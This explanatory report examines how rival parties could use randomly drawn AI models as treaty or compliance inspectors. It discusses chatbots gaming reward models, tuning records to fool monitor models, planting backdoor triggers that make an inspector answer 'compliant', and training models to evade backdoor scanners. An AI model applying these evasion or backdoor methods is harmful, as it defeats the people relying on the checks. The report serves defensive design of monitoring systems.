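All these studies count accidental errors, but an inspected party would look for errors on purpose. The closest well-studied parallel is chatbot training. Developers train a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model, an AI model that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Training often ends up exploiting faults in the scoring, so the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers hoped that averaging the scores of several reward models would prevent this, and in 2023 Coste and colleagues reported encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

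Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less hopeful in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one learned from. They then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one reward model picked the best of many answers, reward models made from a different language model rated the pick much lower than those made from the same one.

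Averaging reward models also worked better when they had different parents. In a test on summaries, a group of five reward models with different parents picked summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time. The rate was 87% for five with the same parent and 85% for a single reward model.

Neither kind of group ended the gaming. Chatbots trained on the average score ended up writing about half of their answers as lists, though only about 8% of answers in the human preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the group overrated these features, so averaging did not help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that reward models became more robust when developers retrained them on the chatbot's latest answers. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some gaming remained after the fourth with every design.

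Under random rotation, a party wants the highest average chance of passing across the pool of models, just as the chatbot's training seeks the highest average score. If the party tunes its records to one model, the others may well catch it. But if it has access to the whole pool and tunes to the average, it will tend to find the weaknesses that all the models share.

### Testing a pool

The parties can test their own pool as follows.

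1. Build test violations of every kind that the agreement forbids, along with honest records that look similar. The testers know the right verdict because they made the records.
2. For each violation, search for ways of presenting it that pass, first against each model separately and then against the whole pool. Keep every version.
3. Run every model on every version several times, with the instructions and settings it would have in a real inspection.
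4. Record how often each model misses each version, and how often it wrongly reports the honest records.
5. For each version, multiply each model's miss rate by its chance of selection and add up the results. The highest total is the party's best chance of passing.

The test includes honest records because a model that reported every record would otherwise look perfect. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models that watch for misbehaviour, the models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Miss rates also varied a lot between kinds of misbehaviour, so a test of only one kind could make a weak pool of models look strong.

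The repeated runs guard against error patterns caused by the test setup. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's errors seemed to follow patterns when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. The patterns disappeared when each answer was drawn independently. Testers who reuse one seed for everything may mistake these patterns for blind spots.

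In a small example, four models each have a 25% chance of selection. For simplicity, each model either always misses a violation or always catches it.

| Test violation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | missed | caught | caught | caught | 25% |
| B | missed | missed | caught | caught | 50% |
| C | caught | caught | missed | caught | 25% |
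| D | missed | missed | caught | missed | 75% |
| E | caught | missed | caught | caught | 25% |
| F | caught | caught | caught | caught | 0% |

The models miss 8 of the 24 combinations, so on average a violation passes a third of the time. A party that knows the table will choose violation D and pass three quarters of the time.

An average over pairs of models can hide this too. Models 1 and 2 miss four violations between them, and both miss two of those, an overlap of 50%. The average overlap across all six pairs is only 19%. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found in their experiments that errors concentrated in a small group of judges could make majority decisions less reliable even as the measured correlation fell. The parties should look at the worst row of the table before any average.

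In this example, the parties can improve the pool by dropping models 1 and 2. If they then draw models 3 and 4 with equal odds, violations C and D each go undetected half the time and the others are always caught. If they add a fifth model that misses only E and draw equally among models 3, 4 and 5, no violation has more than a one-in-three chance of going undetected. They should test the new pool on fresh violations, because models and odds chosen to suit these six may do worse on others.

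### Why random test cases look too good

Testing the pool on readily available violations, such as old cases or examples written without trying to fool anyone, would probably make the pool look better than it is, though it would be easier than doing the search.

Suppose each model in a pool misses 10% of ordinary violations, and 0.5% of violations get past every model. In a sample of 200 violations, the testers would expect one to get past the whole pool, and might well see none. But a party that rehearsed 500 random versions of a violation on its own copies of the models would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that every model misses.

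Inputs that mislead one AI judge can also mislead others, and tuning can make a party's records unlike those a random sample would usually include. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that groups of reward models failed because training pushed the chatbot towards answers far from anything the reward models had learned from, where they all erred in the same direction. Similarly, the image classifiers in the last section resisted attacks built for each other but not an attack built for the whole group.

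If testers try 300 randomly chosen violations and none gets past every model, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of similar violations would. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment could establish that separately written programs fail independently at the tiny failure rates that aircraft need. Inspectors do not have to be nearly that reliable, because catching a cheat half the time can be enough to deter cheating if the penalty is large. But the parties should treat the measured rate at which violations get past every model as the least that a determined cheat could achieve.

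A full search against every candidate model would be slow, so a quicker test could help shorten the list first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which takes less space when the texts share many patterns. After allowing for which characters the models used, the measure predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of exam questions. Pairs in the most different group had about half as much agreement beyond chance as pairs in the most similar group. How far apart the answers were in meaning made almost no difference. The link was weak for any given pair, so the measure could help the parties choose which models to search against but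 could not replace the full search.

### What makes models differ

Training data is probably the most important source of differences. The best evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who found an advantage for reward models with different parent models. The parents had the same design and differed only in their random starting point and their sample of text, and this small difference in data gave a small gain. Hossain and colleagues found that changing only the random seed in the last stage of training helped little. Two judges made this way had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. No one seems to have tested whether training inspectors on deliberately different material makes their blind spots differ more, which would be a useful experiment.

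Using models from different developers is the easiest step, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Kim and colleagues found somewhat less agreement between models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Google models. The study of small models making rough estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Parties might still want different developers for political reasons, but they should not count on those developers' models missing different things.

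Goel and colleagues examined the effect of architecture, the basic design of the network, by comparing a model called Falcon3 with a version built on Mamba, a different design from the usual transformer. They concluded that architecture may matter less than training data, but their results leave room for doubt. Among the models trained to follow instructions, the two Falcon3 versions had a similarity of 0.11, while the transformer version and Meta's Llama 3.1, which come from different companies, scored 0.17. The Mamba version and Llama scored 0.07. So a change of design went with a larger drop in similarity than a change of company did, at least for these few small models. For the versions without instruction training, the order was reversed.

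*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) similarly found that RoBERTa's errors overlapped less with those of chatbot-style models than the chatbot-style models' errors overlapped with each other. RoBERTa is an older kind of model that sorts text into categories instead of writing it, but it also differs from the others in training and size, so its design may not be the cause.

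Mixing strong and weak models produces the least overlap in errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. But the leading models were wrong about 11% of the time and the small ones 34%, which makes the low overlap less useful for rotation. If those figures were fooling risks, choosing at random between one model of each kind would be worse than always using the stronger one, by the rule for two models in the last section. A weak model that catches a few things the strong ones miss is more useful as a second reader than in the rotation.

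The remaining option is to give the models different evidence. One might read the training code, another the electricity records and a third the purchase orders for chips. A party that did not know which records the inspector would read would have to falsify all of them consistently to hide a violation. This argument seems sound, but no one seems to have measured how much the approach helps. A model that reads only the electricity records will also miss any violation that leaves no trace in them. Smaller changes to what a model sees make little difference. In Song's experiment, withholding the original requirements from the reviewing model changed its score by at most three points, and Hossain and colleagues found that judges with the same style of instructions were no more alike than judges with different styles.

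## Agreeing on a pool of inspectors and sealing it

The joint test for blind spots needs a list of candidate models, and whoever draws up that list can fill it with lenient ones.

### When the inspected choose their inspectors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who measures their air and water pollution. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in their study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

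They ran an experiment with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The audit rules stayed the same for 240 of the factories. For the other 233, the researchers drew each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

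Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old rules. The auditors had reported soot and dust within the legal limit at 93% of these factories, but the repeat readings were over the limit at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Factories under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

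Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported higher, more accurate readings at the factories that had not chosen them.

Random assignment may not explain the whole improvement, because Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together and cannot separate their effects. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, however often someone repeated the readings. If the fee did not cover the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to invent the numbers. More inspections on their own seem to have done little. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes another part of the trial, which raised government inspections from about two to four a year per factory. In a preliminary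 analysis, this did not significantly reduce pollution.

Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and neither auditors nor regulators have a say in the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own network.

Although an AI model has no interest in repeat business, the company that makes it does, so if inspected parties can refuse models, the company has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. The parties could weaken that reason by paying every supplier the same fee from a common fund, whatever its models report. They could also copy the surprise visits by secretly mixing test records that contain known violations with the real ones, and dropping any model that misses too many.

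### Nomination, joint development or a neutral body

In the simplest arrangement, A and B each nominate four models for a pool of eight. Each knows that its own four are free of tampering by the other. But when A is inspected, half of the draws pick a model that A supplied. If A has made sure that those models overlook its violation, it passes at least 50% of the time.

If A's models were excluded from inspections of A, B would be the only supplier and might choose models that raise false alarms. It would be better to draw one model from each list and let a report from either lead to a closer look. A then gains nothing by rigging its own models, because one of B's reads the same records. False alarms from B's models can take up A's time, but they cannot by themselves establish that A broke the rules.

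Joint development avoids the division into camps. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) compares ways of building instruments that check nuclear warheads. Usually one side builds the instrument and must then convince the other to trust it, though the other may have very little chance to examine it. If they build it together, both know the design, each keeps an identical reference copy, and either can veto the result. Neither may include a "black box", meaning any part the other does not fully understand.

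Today's AI models fail that last condition, because even their makers do not fully understand how they reach an answer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers research on verification well suited to cooperation between rivals, but warns that a participant could plant a backdoor in infrastructure that the two sides build together. A single joint team working from one body of data would also probably produce eight models with much the same blind spots. Joint work therefore seems better suited to the test violations and the software around the models than to the models themselves.

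Treaties among many states often leave inspection to a neutral body. In arms-control data from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral ones. Institutions also carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which are checks that follow a suspicion, in the data behind Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks describes a technical secretariat for AI that rivals would govern jointly. Such a body would more likely choose among models that companies had already made, because it would struggle to build its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

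States will want a veto over a neutral body's choices, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* shows how to limit one. The convention's secretariat sends each state a list of proposed inspectors. The state has 30 days to object, and silence counts as acceptance. It can also object later to an inspector already on the list, and that objection takes effect after 30 days. But once the state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. It must accept enough inspectors to allow rotation. If its refusals hamper the secretariat's work, the head of the secretariat refers the matter to the Executive Council, which is made up of member states.

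A state can do a lot of damage with a veto even when it follows the rules. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. Grossi (2023) wrote in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including enrichment experts, though he conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

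Vetoes could be even more precise with AI models. Suppose a neutral body proposes twelve models, and only two of them catch the trick that A plans to use. If A can test the candidates first, it needs only two vetoes to make the trick pass every time. The parties could reduce this risk by allowing vetoes only over suppliers, and only before anyone knows which models a supplier will offer. After that, a model would enter the pool if it passed a qualifying test, with fixed pass marks for catching violations and for not flagging honest records, and then the joint test against the rest of the pool.

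The inspected party also needs to know that the inspector will not harm it. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the observed country can examine the aircraft before the flight, to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply the aircraft itself. An inspected party could likewise supply the computer that runs an inspector model, although the other side would then need assurance that the computer was running the model correctly.

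### Ten copies, one of them doctored

Arms-control engineers have long worked on that problem. To check a warhead without revealing its design, the visiting side (the monitor) may see only a red or green light on an instrument in the host's own building. Both sides want to be the last to examine the instrument in private, but only one can be. The host wants to be sure the instrument will leak nothing, and the monitor wants to be sure nobody has rigged it.

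Engineers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described a way out in 2010. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, set out four steps:

1. The host presents several identical copies of the instrument.
2. The monitor picks one at random for the measurement.
3. The monitor picks one or more others at random to take home.
4. Because the copies are identical, what the monitor learns by taking these apart also holds for the one in use.

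The 2012 version adds that the host checks every copy for leaks beforehand, and that both sides seal the remaining copies as spares.

Suppose the host brings ten copies, one of them doctored, and the monitor picks one at random to use and four to examine at home. If the examination never fails, the monitor has a 10% chance of using the doctored copy and a 40% chance of finding it. The other 50% of the time, it stays among the spares. If the host doctors two copies, its chance of having one used undetected rises only to 11%, while the monitor's chance of finding at least one rises to 67%.

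If all five idle spares later go into service without further examination, the doctored copy has a 60% chance of being used at some point. The monitor should therefore take some of the spares home to examine each time it draws one.

MacArthur and colleagues warn that the monitor must still validate the equipment after random selection, although it can do so in a place where it has as much time and access as it wants. It must be able to tell a good instrument from a doctored one. It must also be sure that neither the copy in use nor the copy it took home has changed since the selection. This assurance, which they call "continuity of knowledge", is hard to maintain when one of the copies is in the host's building.

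Checking that a copy has not changed is easier for an AI model than for a radiation detector, because comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical. The machines that run the models still need the Los Alamos treatment. But validating a model is much harder than validating a detector, because an engineer who takes the model home and reads every number in it still may not know what it will do.

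### Hidden triggers

A nominator can train a model that inspects well unless a certain phrase appears in the records, perhaps an odd comment in the code, and then always answers "compliant". This is worse than offering a lenient model. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the planted behaviour a backdoor. The other side could also plant a backdoor that reports a violation whenever the records contain an innocent phrase its rival often uses.

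Ordinary testing will not find a trigger, because nobody knows which phrase to try. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, similarly warned that a "hidden switch" could make a warhead instrument work correctly in tests but give altered results in use. One precaution he lists is "blind buys", in which inspectors purchase parts anonymously so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. The parties could do something similar by choosing models that companies released publicly before the negotiations began.

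There are now several ways to search for triggers:

- Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to make a model repeat the examples that someone used to plant the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with simple backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but it offers no guarantee.
- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) with those of the trusted model it started from, and looks for words to which it has become unusually sensitive. On small models, this picked out a word of the trigger in every ordinary backdoor he tried.
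- Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. The imitation never sees the trigger, so the two models behave differently inside when a prompt comes near it.

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues can hint at a backdoor even when no test prompt contains the exact trigger. One of their models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behavior differed from ordinary ones by about 204 standard deviations, and near misses differed by about 4. The signal was much weaker for a backdoor that needed two conditions at once, at about 7 standard deviations for triggering prompts and 4 for near misses.

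A nominator that found one way past the scanner would use it in all four rigged models, so the scanner's misses would not be independent. If they were, a scanner that misses 5 models in 41 would let all four through only about 0.02% of the time. A published qualifying test is itself an inspector, so the nominator can practice evading it. Khilar tested this kind of evasion on his own method by training models to keep his measure low. The method then failed, while the backdoors worked as well as before. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar evasion and could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but their attacker did not know which prompts the defender would use.

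The parties should therefore draw the test prompts and detection methods at random only after nominators have sealed their models. They could also require every nominated model to be a modified version of a public one, because Khilar's method and Haselhorst and colleagues' method both need a clean reference to compare against.

This will not catch everything. Khilar cites proofs that, at least in some kinds of network, someone who constructs a model's weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient examination of them will find. Backdoors planted by training on doctored examples may be easier to detect, but this is still debated. Drawing one model from each side's list remains the best protection, since A's trigger has no effect on B's model.

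### What to seal

After testing, the parties seal the models. The seal has to cover more than each model's name, because the maker can change the model behind the name, and more than its weights, because several other things also affect the verdict.

| Part | How a change after the draw could alter the verdict |
|---|---|
| Weights | A different model inspects |
| Instructions | One added sentence tells the model to treat gaps in the logs as routine |
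| Sampling settings | The model answers more randomly, or runs once instead of taking a majority of five runs |
| Reporting threshold | A score of 80 out of 100 no longer counts as a violation |
| Software | The program that feeds in the records cuts off long files before the end |

Each part needs its own hash. If the parties want to keep the models secret, each hash also has to cover a long secret value, as in the commitment to a number from 1 to 8. Otherwise a rival could find a reporting threshold by hashing guesses, and could identify a publicly available model by hashing the weights of every public model.

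Hashing five parts of each of the eight models produces 40 hashes. The parties would combine these into a single published code by building a Merkle tree as follows.

1. Hash each part of a model together with its secret value.
2. Write a model's five codes one after another and hash the result, which gives one fingerprint per model.
3. Number the fingerprints 0 to 7 and hash them in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on), which gives four codes.
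4. Hash those four in pairs to get two, and hash the two together to get one, called the root.

Both parties sign and publish the root. Any change to any part of any model would change it.

Suppose the draw picks model 3, and its holder wants to prove that it was in the pool. The holder shows the model's parts and secret values, along with three codes: the fingerprint of model 2, the joint code for models 0 and 1, and the joint code for models 4 to 7. A checker computes model 3's fingerprint, hashes it with model 2's, hashes the result with the code for 0 and 1, and hashes that with the code for 4 to 7. If the result equals the published root, model 3 was in that slot when the parties sealed the pool. The checker learns nothing about the other seven models.

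For eight models, a plain list of fingerprints would work almost as well. The tree helps more with larger pools, since each proof for a pool of 1,000 needs only ten extra codes. Because each part has its own secret value, a holder can also reveal one part without the others, such as showing an inspected party the reporting threshold but not the instructions. The root proves only what the parties agreed to, so they need a separate way to show that the sealed model is the one that ran.

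### One model entered many times

The secret values allow a new kind of cheating, known as stuffing the pool. If A enters the same model in four of the eight slots, with fresh secret values each time, the four fingerprints look unrelated. B believes that A has a one-in-eight chance of guessing its next inspector, but A will face that model half the time and can tune its records to it.

If all the models are open, the parties can hash them without the secret values, so identical models will have identical hashes. In a sealed pool, a neutral checker could compare the plain hashes in private. Without a neutral checker, the parties can use the Los Alamos method, which cryptographers call cut-and-choose. For example, A seals ten models, B picks four at random, and A must open them for B to examine. The parties then exclude those four because B has seen them, and put the other six into the pool.

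If five of A's ten entries were the same model, B would find at least two copies among its four about 74% of the time. The method also works against hidden triggers, to the extent that B can recognise them. If three of the ten entries were rigged, B would open none of them about 17% of the time. If one were rigged, B would leave it unopened 60% of the time, but it would then be only one of the six remaining.

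Comparing hashes catches only exact copies. If A changes one number among the billions in a model's weights, the hash is completely different but the model behaves the same. The parties therefore have to run all the models on the same test cases and look for pairs that make nearly the same mistakes. Some pairs will look like copies even though nobody meant to cheat, as with the Google and Writer models in the last section.

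The parties can deal with near copies by giving the whole group the same chance of selection as a single model. If four of eight entries are near copies, the group and each of the other four models have a one-in-five chance, which cuts A's chance of meeting its favourite from 50% to 20%.

### Open, sealed and later-published pools

The parties also have to decide who may see the models and when. In an open pool, everyone has a copy of every model. In a sealed pool, only the root is public. In a later-published pool, the models are secret while in use and become public once they are retired.

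| Pool | What an inspected party can tune to | For how long | What it can check for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Every model in the pool | As long as the model serves | Everything, before the first inspection |
| Sealed | Only models it nominated or can guess | As long as the model serves | Nothing about the other models |
| Later-published | Models it nominated or can guess, and retired models that resemble current ones | Until the resemblance fades | Everything, but only after a model retires |

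An open pool gives the inspected party the most time to search for conduct that fools many models at once, and the party's search tools will improve over the years. But an open pool also lets an honest party test its own logs before an inspection.

Sealing the pool protects less than it seems to if the parties filled it themselves, because each party knows which models it nominated. Suppose party A finds conduct that fools all four of its own nominees, and each of party B's four has a 60% chance of missing it, the rough figure derived in the last section from errors that leading models share. If the parties draw one model from all eight, A passes inspection about 80% of the time. A sealed pool works better if a neutral body fills it or the parties draw one model from each party's list.

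Secrecy also fails if there are few candidates. If everyone knows that the pool consists of eight of the twenty best public models, A can tune to all twenty.

Every verdict also reveals a little about the pool. A party that receives forty verdicts a year gradually learns which kinds of records the pool tends to fail, and it learns faster if it is also told which slot made each decision.

If the models are published later, how long they stay secret depends on how fast they retire. If one of eight retires every three months, each serves for two years, and an inspected party waits at most two years to see the model that judged it. If two retire every three months, the longest wait falls to one year, but the parties have to find eight new models a year instead of four. They may run out of good models that differ enough from one another.

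A party that wants to cheat can also practise on retired models. A supplier's next model will often share much of its training data with its last one, so conduct that fools the retired model may also fool its successor. The parties could reduce this risk by replacing each retired model with one from a different family.

### Withdrawing models and adding new ones

Someone will eventually find a serious fault in one of the models, such as a hidden trigger or a class of violations that it misses. A party that looks hard for faults only in the strict models can make the pool more lenient through a series of justified withdrawals, without ever using a veto. The parties could require each report to include a test case that others can rerun, and search every model for the same kind of fault before they withdraw any. They should also set a minimum size for the pool, because shrinking it from eight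 models to five raises the chance of guessing the next inspector from 12.5% to 20%.

No one should choose the replacement either. The parties can seal several reserve models along with the pool, as the Los Alamos procedure does with its spare instruments, and draw one at random when a place opens up. Each reserve has to pass the joint test with the models that remain.

The withdrawn model's old verdicts also need review. Another model can re-examine the same records, because the inspected parties committed to them before each draw.

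Even a pool without faults has to change over time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspection rules for AI to need continuous revision because AI capabilities advance in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A two-year-old inspector model may have to read records that a much stronger model helped falsify. Agreeing on a published timetable for replacing models is easier than negotiating over each new one.

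Each change to the pool produces a new root, and the parties should keep the old roots so that past inspections can still be checked. A new pool should apply only to records that the inspected party has not yet fixed. Otherwise the other party could choose new models to suit records it already knows something about.

A party could also cheat between the draw and the inspection. If it knew of a fault in a model, it could keep quiet until that model was drawn at an inconvenient time for that party, then demand a new draw. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses the same tactic by barring states from removing inspectors after notice of an inspection. For AI inspectors, the drawn model could go ahead with the inspection while a second model, drawn from the rest of the pool, examines the same records.

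## Drawing a random number together by commitment and reveal

Once the parties have sealed the pool and the inspected party has fixed its records, they need a random seed to pick the inspector. Neither side will accept a number the other chose, and rivals may not agree on a neutral person to choose it. They can generate the number together just by exchanging messages, but whoever learns the result first can back out.

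### Coin flipping by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagines that Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Bob does not want to call heads and then rely on Alice to tell him how the coin landed.

Alice and Bob agree on a function f that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x). Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then sends x, and Bob computes f(x) himself to check that she has not switched numbers. Bob had to guess without knowing x, and Alice could not change x after hearing his guess, so neither controlled the result.

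For this to work, f must hide even whether x is odd, and Blum was not sure that such functions exist. He gave a second version that needs only a number n that Alice cannot factor. Bob makes n by multiplying two secret primes, and Alice sends the remainder when x² is divided by n. Take n = 3 × 7 = 21. If Alice picks 4, she sends 16, but 10, 11 and 17 would also have given 16. A quick calculation sorts these numbers into two types, 4 and 17 in one and 10 and 11 in the other, and Bob guesses the type of Alice's number. He cannot work it out from 16, which fits both types equally well. To cheat, Alice would have to find a number of the other type, which would let her factor n. For example, the difference between 10 and 4 is 6, which shares the factor 3 with 21. Blum's n had 160 digits, and computers can now factor numbers of that size, so parties today would use a hash instead.

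Alice learns the result before Bob, so if she dislikes it, she can stop replying and say that his guess never arrived. Blum's remedy was to have both sides sign their messages, so that a judge could order them to finish. Rival states have no such judge, and much of the later work is about how to do without one.

### The protocol for two parties and for many

Commit-reveal is the modern form, in which both parties contribute a number. With eight models numbered 0 to 7, parties A and B would proceed as follows.

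1. Each privately picks a random number from 0 to 7.
2. Each publishes a commitment, the hash of its number followed by a long random string.
3. When both commitments are public, each reveals its number and string.
4. Each hashes the other's line and compares the result with the commitment.
5. They add the two numbers, divide by eight and take the remainder.

If A picks 6 and B picks 3, the sum is 9 and the remainder is 1, so model 1 inspects. A real draw would use much longer numbers, but the reasoning is the same.

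One honest party is enough to make the result random. Suppose B chose 3 to steer the result and A chose at random. A's eight possible numbers then lead to models 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1 and 2, so each model still has a one-in-eight chance. B could gain an advantage only by basing its choice on A's number, but B had to commit before seeing that number.

The committed line should also contain the party's name and the inspection number. Otherwise B could wait for A's commitment, publish the same one, and repeat A's line after A revealed it. The sum would then be twice A's number, so only models 0, 2, 4 and 6 could come up. *EIP-8321* (Wedderburn, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a draft change to the Ethereum blockchain, instead hashes each new number together with the running result, so that a copied number cannot cancel the original.

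The protocol works the same way for any number of parties. The result is random if at least one participant chooses its number at random and every participant opens its commitment (Christ, Choi and Bonneau, *Cornucopia*, 2024). A state that suspects all the others of conspiring can therefore join and rely on its own random number, as long as nobody refuses to reveal.

### The last party to reveal

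Suppose B has revealed its number and A, the inspected party, has not. A can now work out that model 5 will inspect, and knows that model 5 will catch it. A may then refuse to reveal its number, so the parties need a rule for what happens if it does.

Suppose the rule is to use B's number alone if A withholds its own. A already knows which model that would give, so it can choose between two random draws by revealing its number or withholding it. Its chance of getting one particular model out of the eight rises from 12.5% to 1 − (7/8)², or 23.4%. If its doctored records would fool four of the eight, its chance of getting one of those four rises from 50% to 75%.

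With more parties, several may conspire. Two conspirators who reveal last can reveal both numbers, either one, or neither, so they can choose among four draws. Each further conspirator doubles the number of possible draws.

| Conspirators who reveal last | Draws to choose from | Chance of one favoured model | Chance of any of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 23.4% | 75% |
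| 2 | 4 | 41.4% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 65.6% | 99.6% |

Starting again after each refusal is worse, because a party that may refuse without limit can wait for any model it likes.

If A's chance of escaping detection rises from 50% to 75%, the penalty needed to deter cheating triples. B may also want to reveal last, to steer the draw towards a model that judges A's log-keeping harshly.

### Why messages alone cannot solve it

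Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages between two parties can remove this bias entirely. In his setting, each party has its own private source of randomness and ordinary computing power. Either may stop at any point, and the other must still settle on heads or tails. If the exchange has r rounds, and two honest parties would end up with the same answer with probability at least ½ + ε, then one party can stop early in a way that moves the other's chance of heads at least ε/(4r + 1) away from ½.

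If honest parties always agree, ε is ½, and the unavoidable bias is at least 5.6 percentage points with two rounds, 1.2 with ten and 0.12 with a hundred.

Before the two parties exchange any messages, the answers they would each give on their own are unrelated, but by the end the answers match. Some of the messages must therefore bring the answers closer together, and a party that works out its own answer before each message can stop at a moment that suits it.

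Cleve also described a protocol in which the parties toss r coins one after another and take the majority, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. If one party stops, the other finishes the tosses alone. With 101 tosses, any given toss decides the majority only about 8% of the time, so stopping gains a few percentage points at most. But the parties need all 101 exchanges to get one yes-or-no answer, and choosing among eight models takes three such answers.

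With more than two parties, the same limit applies when half or more of them may conspire. If a majority is honest, the parties can share out pieces of each number in advance, so that any majority can rebuild a missing number. As Christ and colleagues point out, a dishonest majority could then rebuild all the numbers early and know the result before anyone else. With two parties, the only majority is both of them, so this repair doesn't help A and B.

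### Making refusal expensive

The simplest fix is to count a refusal as a failed inspection. Then A gains nothing by refusing when it has drawn a model that will catch it, because the result is the same as being caught.

A weaker penalty with a fallback draw may not be enough. Let G be what A gains if its violation passes, L what it loses if the inspector reports it, R the penalty for refusing to reveal, and p the chance that A can fool the model chosen by the fallback draw. If A reveals, it loses L. If it refuses, it pays R but has a chance p of gaining G instead of losing L. A therefore benefits from refusing whenever p × (G + L) is larger than R. If A can fool half the pool, and G and L are each 100 million dollars, the penalty must exceed 100 million dollars.

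Honest parties will sometimes miss a deadline by accident. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg report in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) that small operators on Ethereum miss roughly 1–2% of their turns. At that rate, an honest party taking part in forty draws a year would have a 33–55% chance of missing at least one. Longer deadlines would reduce this risk, and an inspection can wait a day, compared with less than a minute for an Ethereum block.

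Deposits make the penalty automatic, because each party hands over money before the draw and forfeits it if it does not reveal its number. This can work for companies, whose gains from cheating can be roughly estimated in money. A state that wants to hide a military training run might accept losing any realistic deposit. The parties would also need someone to hold the money, and if they trusted an institution enough for that, they could probably ask it to draw the number.

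### Recovering the missing number

Cleve's attack requires a party to work out the result before it has to send its next message. A delay function leaves too little time for this. It has many steps, and each needs the output of the one before, so adding computers does not speed it up. A verifiable delay function also produces a proof of its output that others can check quickly.

The investment firm a16z crypto describes one use of the idea on its research pages, in which the parties replace ordinary commitments with timed ones. The owner can open a timed commitment at once, and anyone else can open it by doing the slow calculation. If A refuses to reveal, B computes A's number and the draw goes ahead. The calculation must take longer than the period for making commitments, or A could open B's commitment before choosing its own number.

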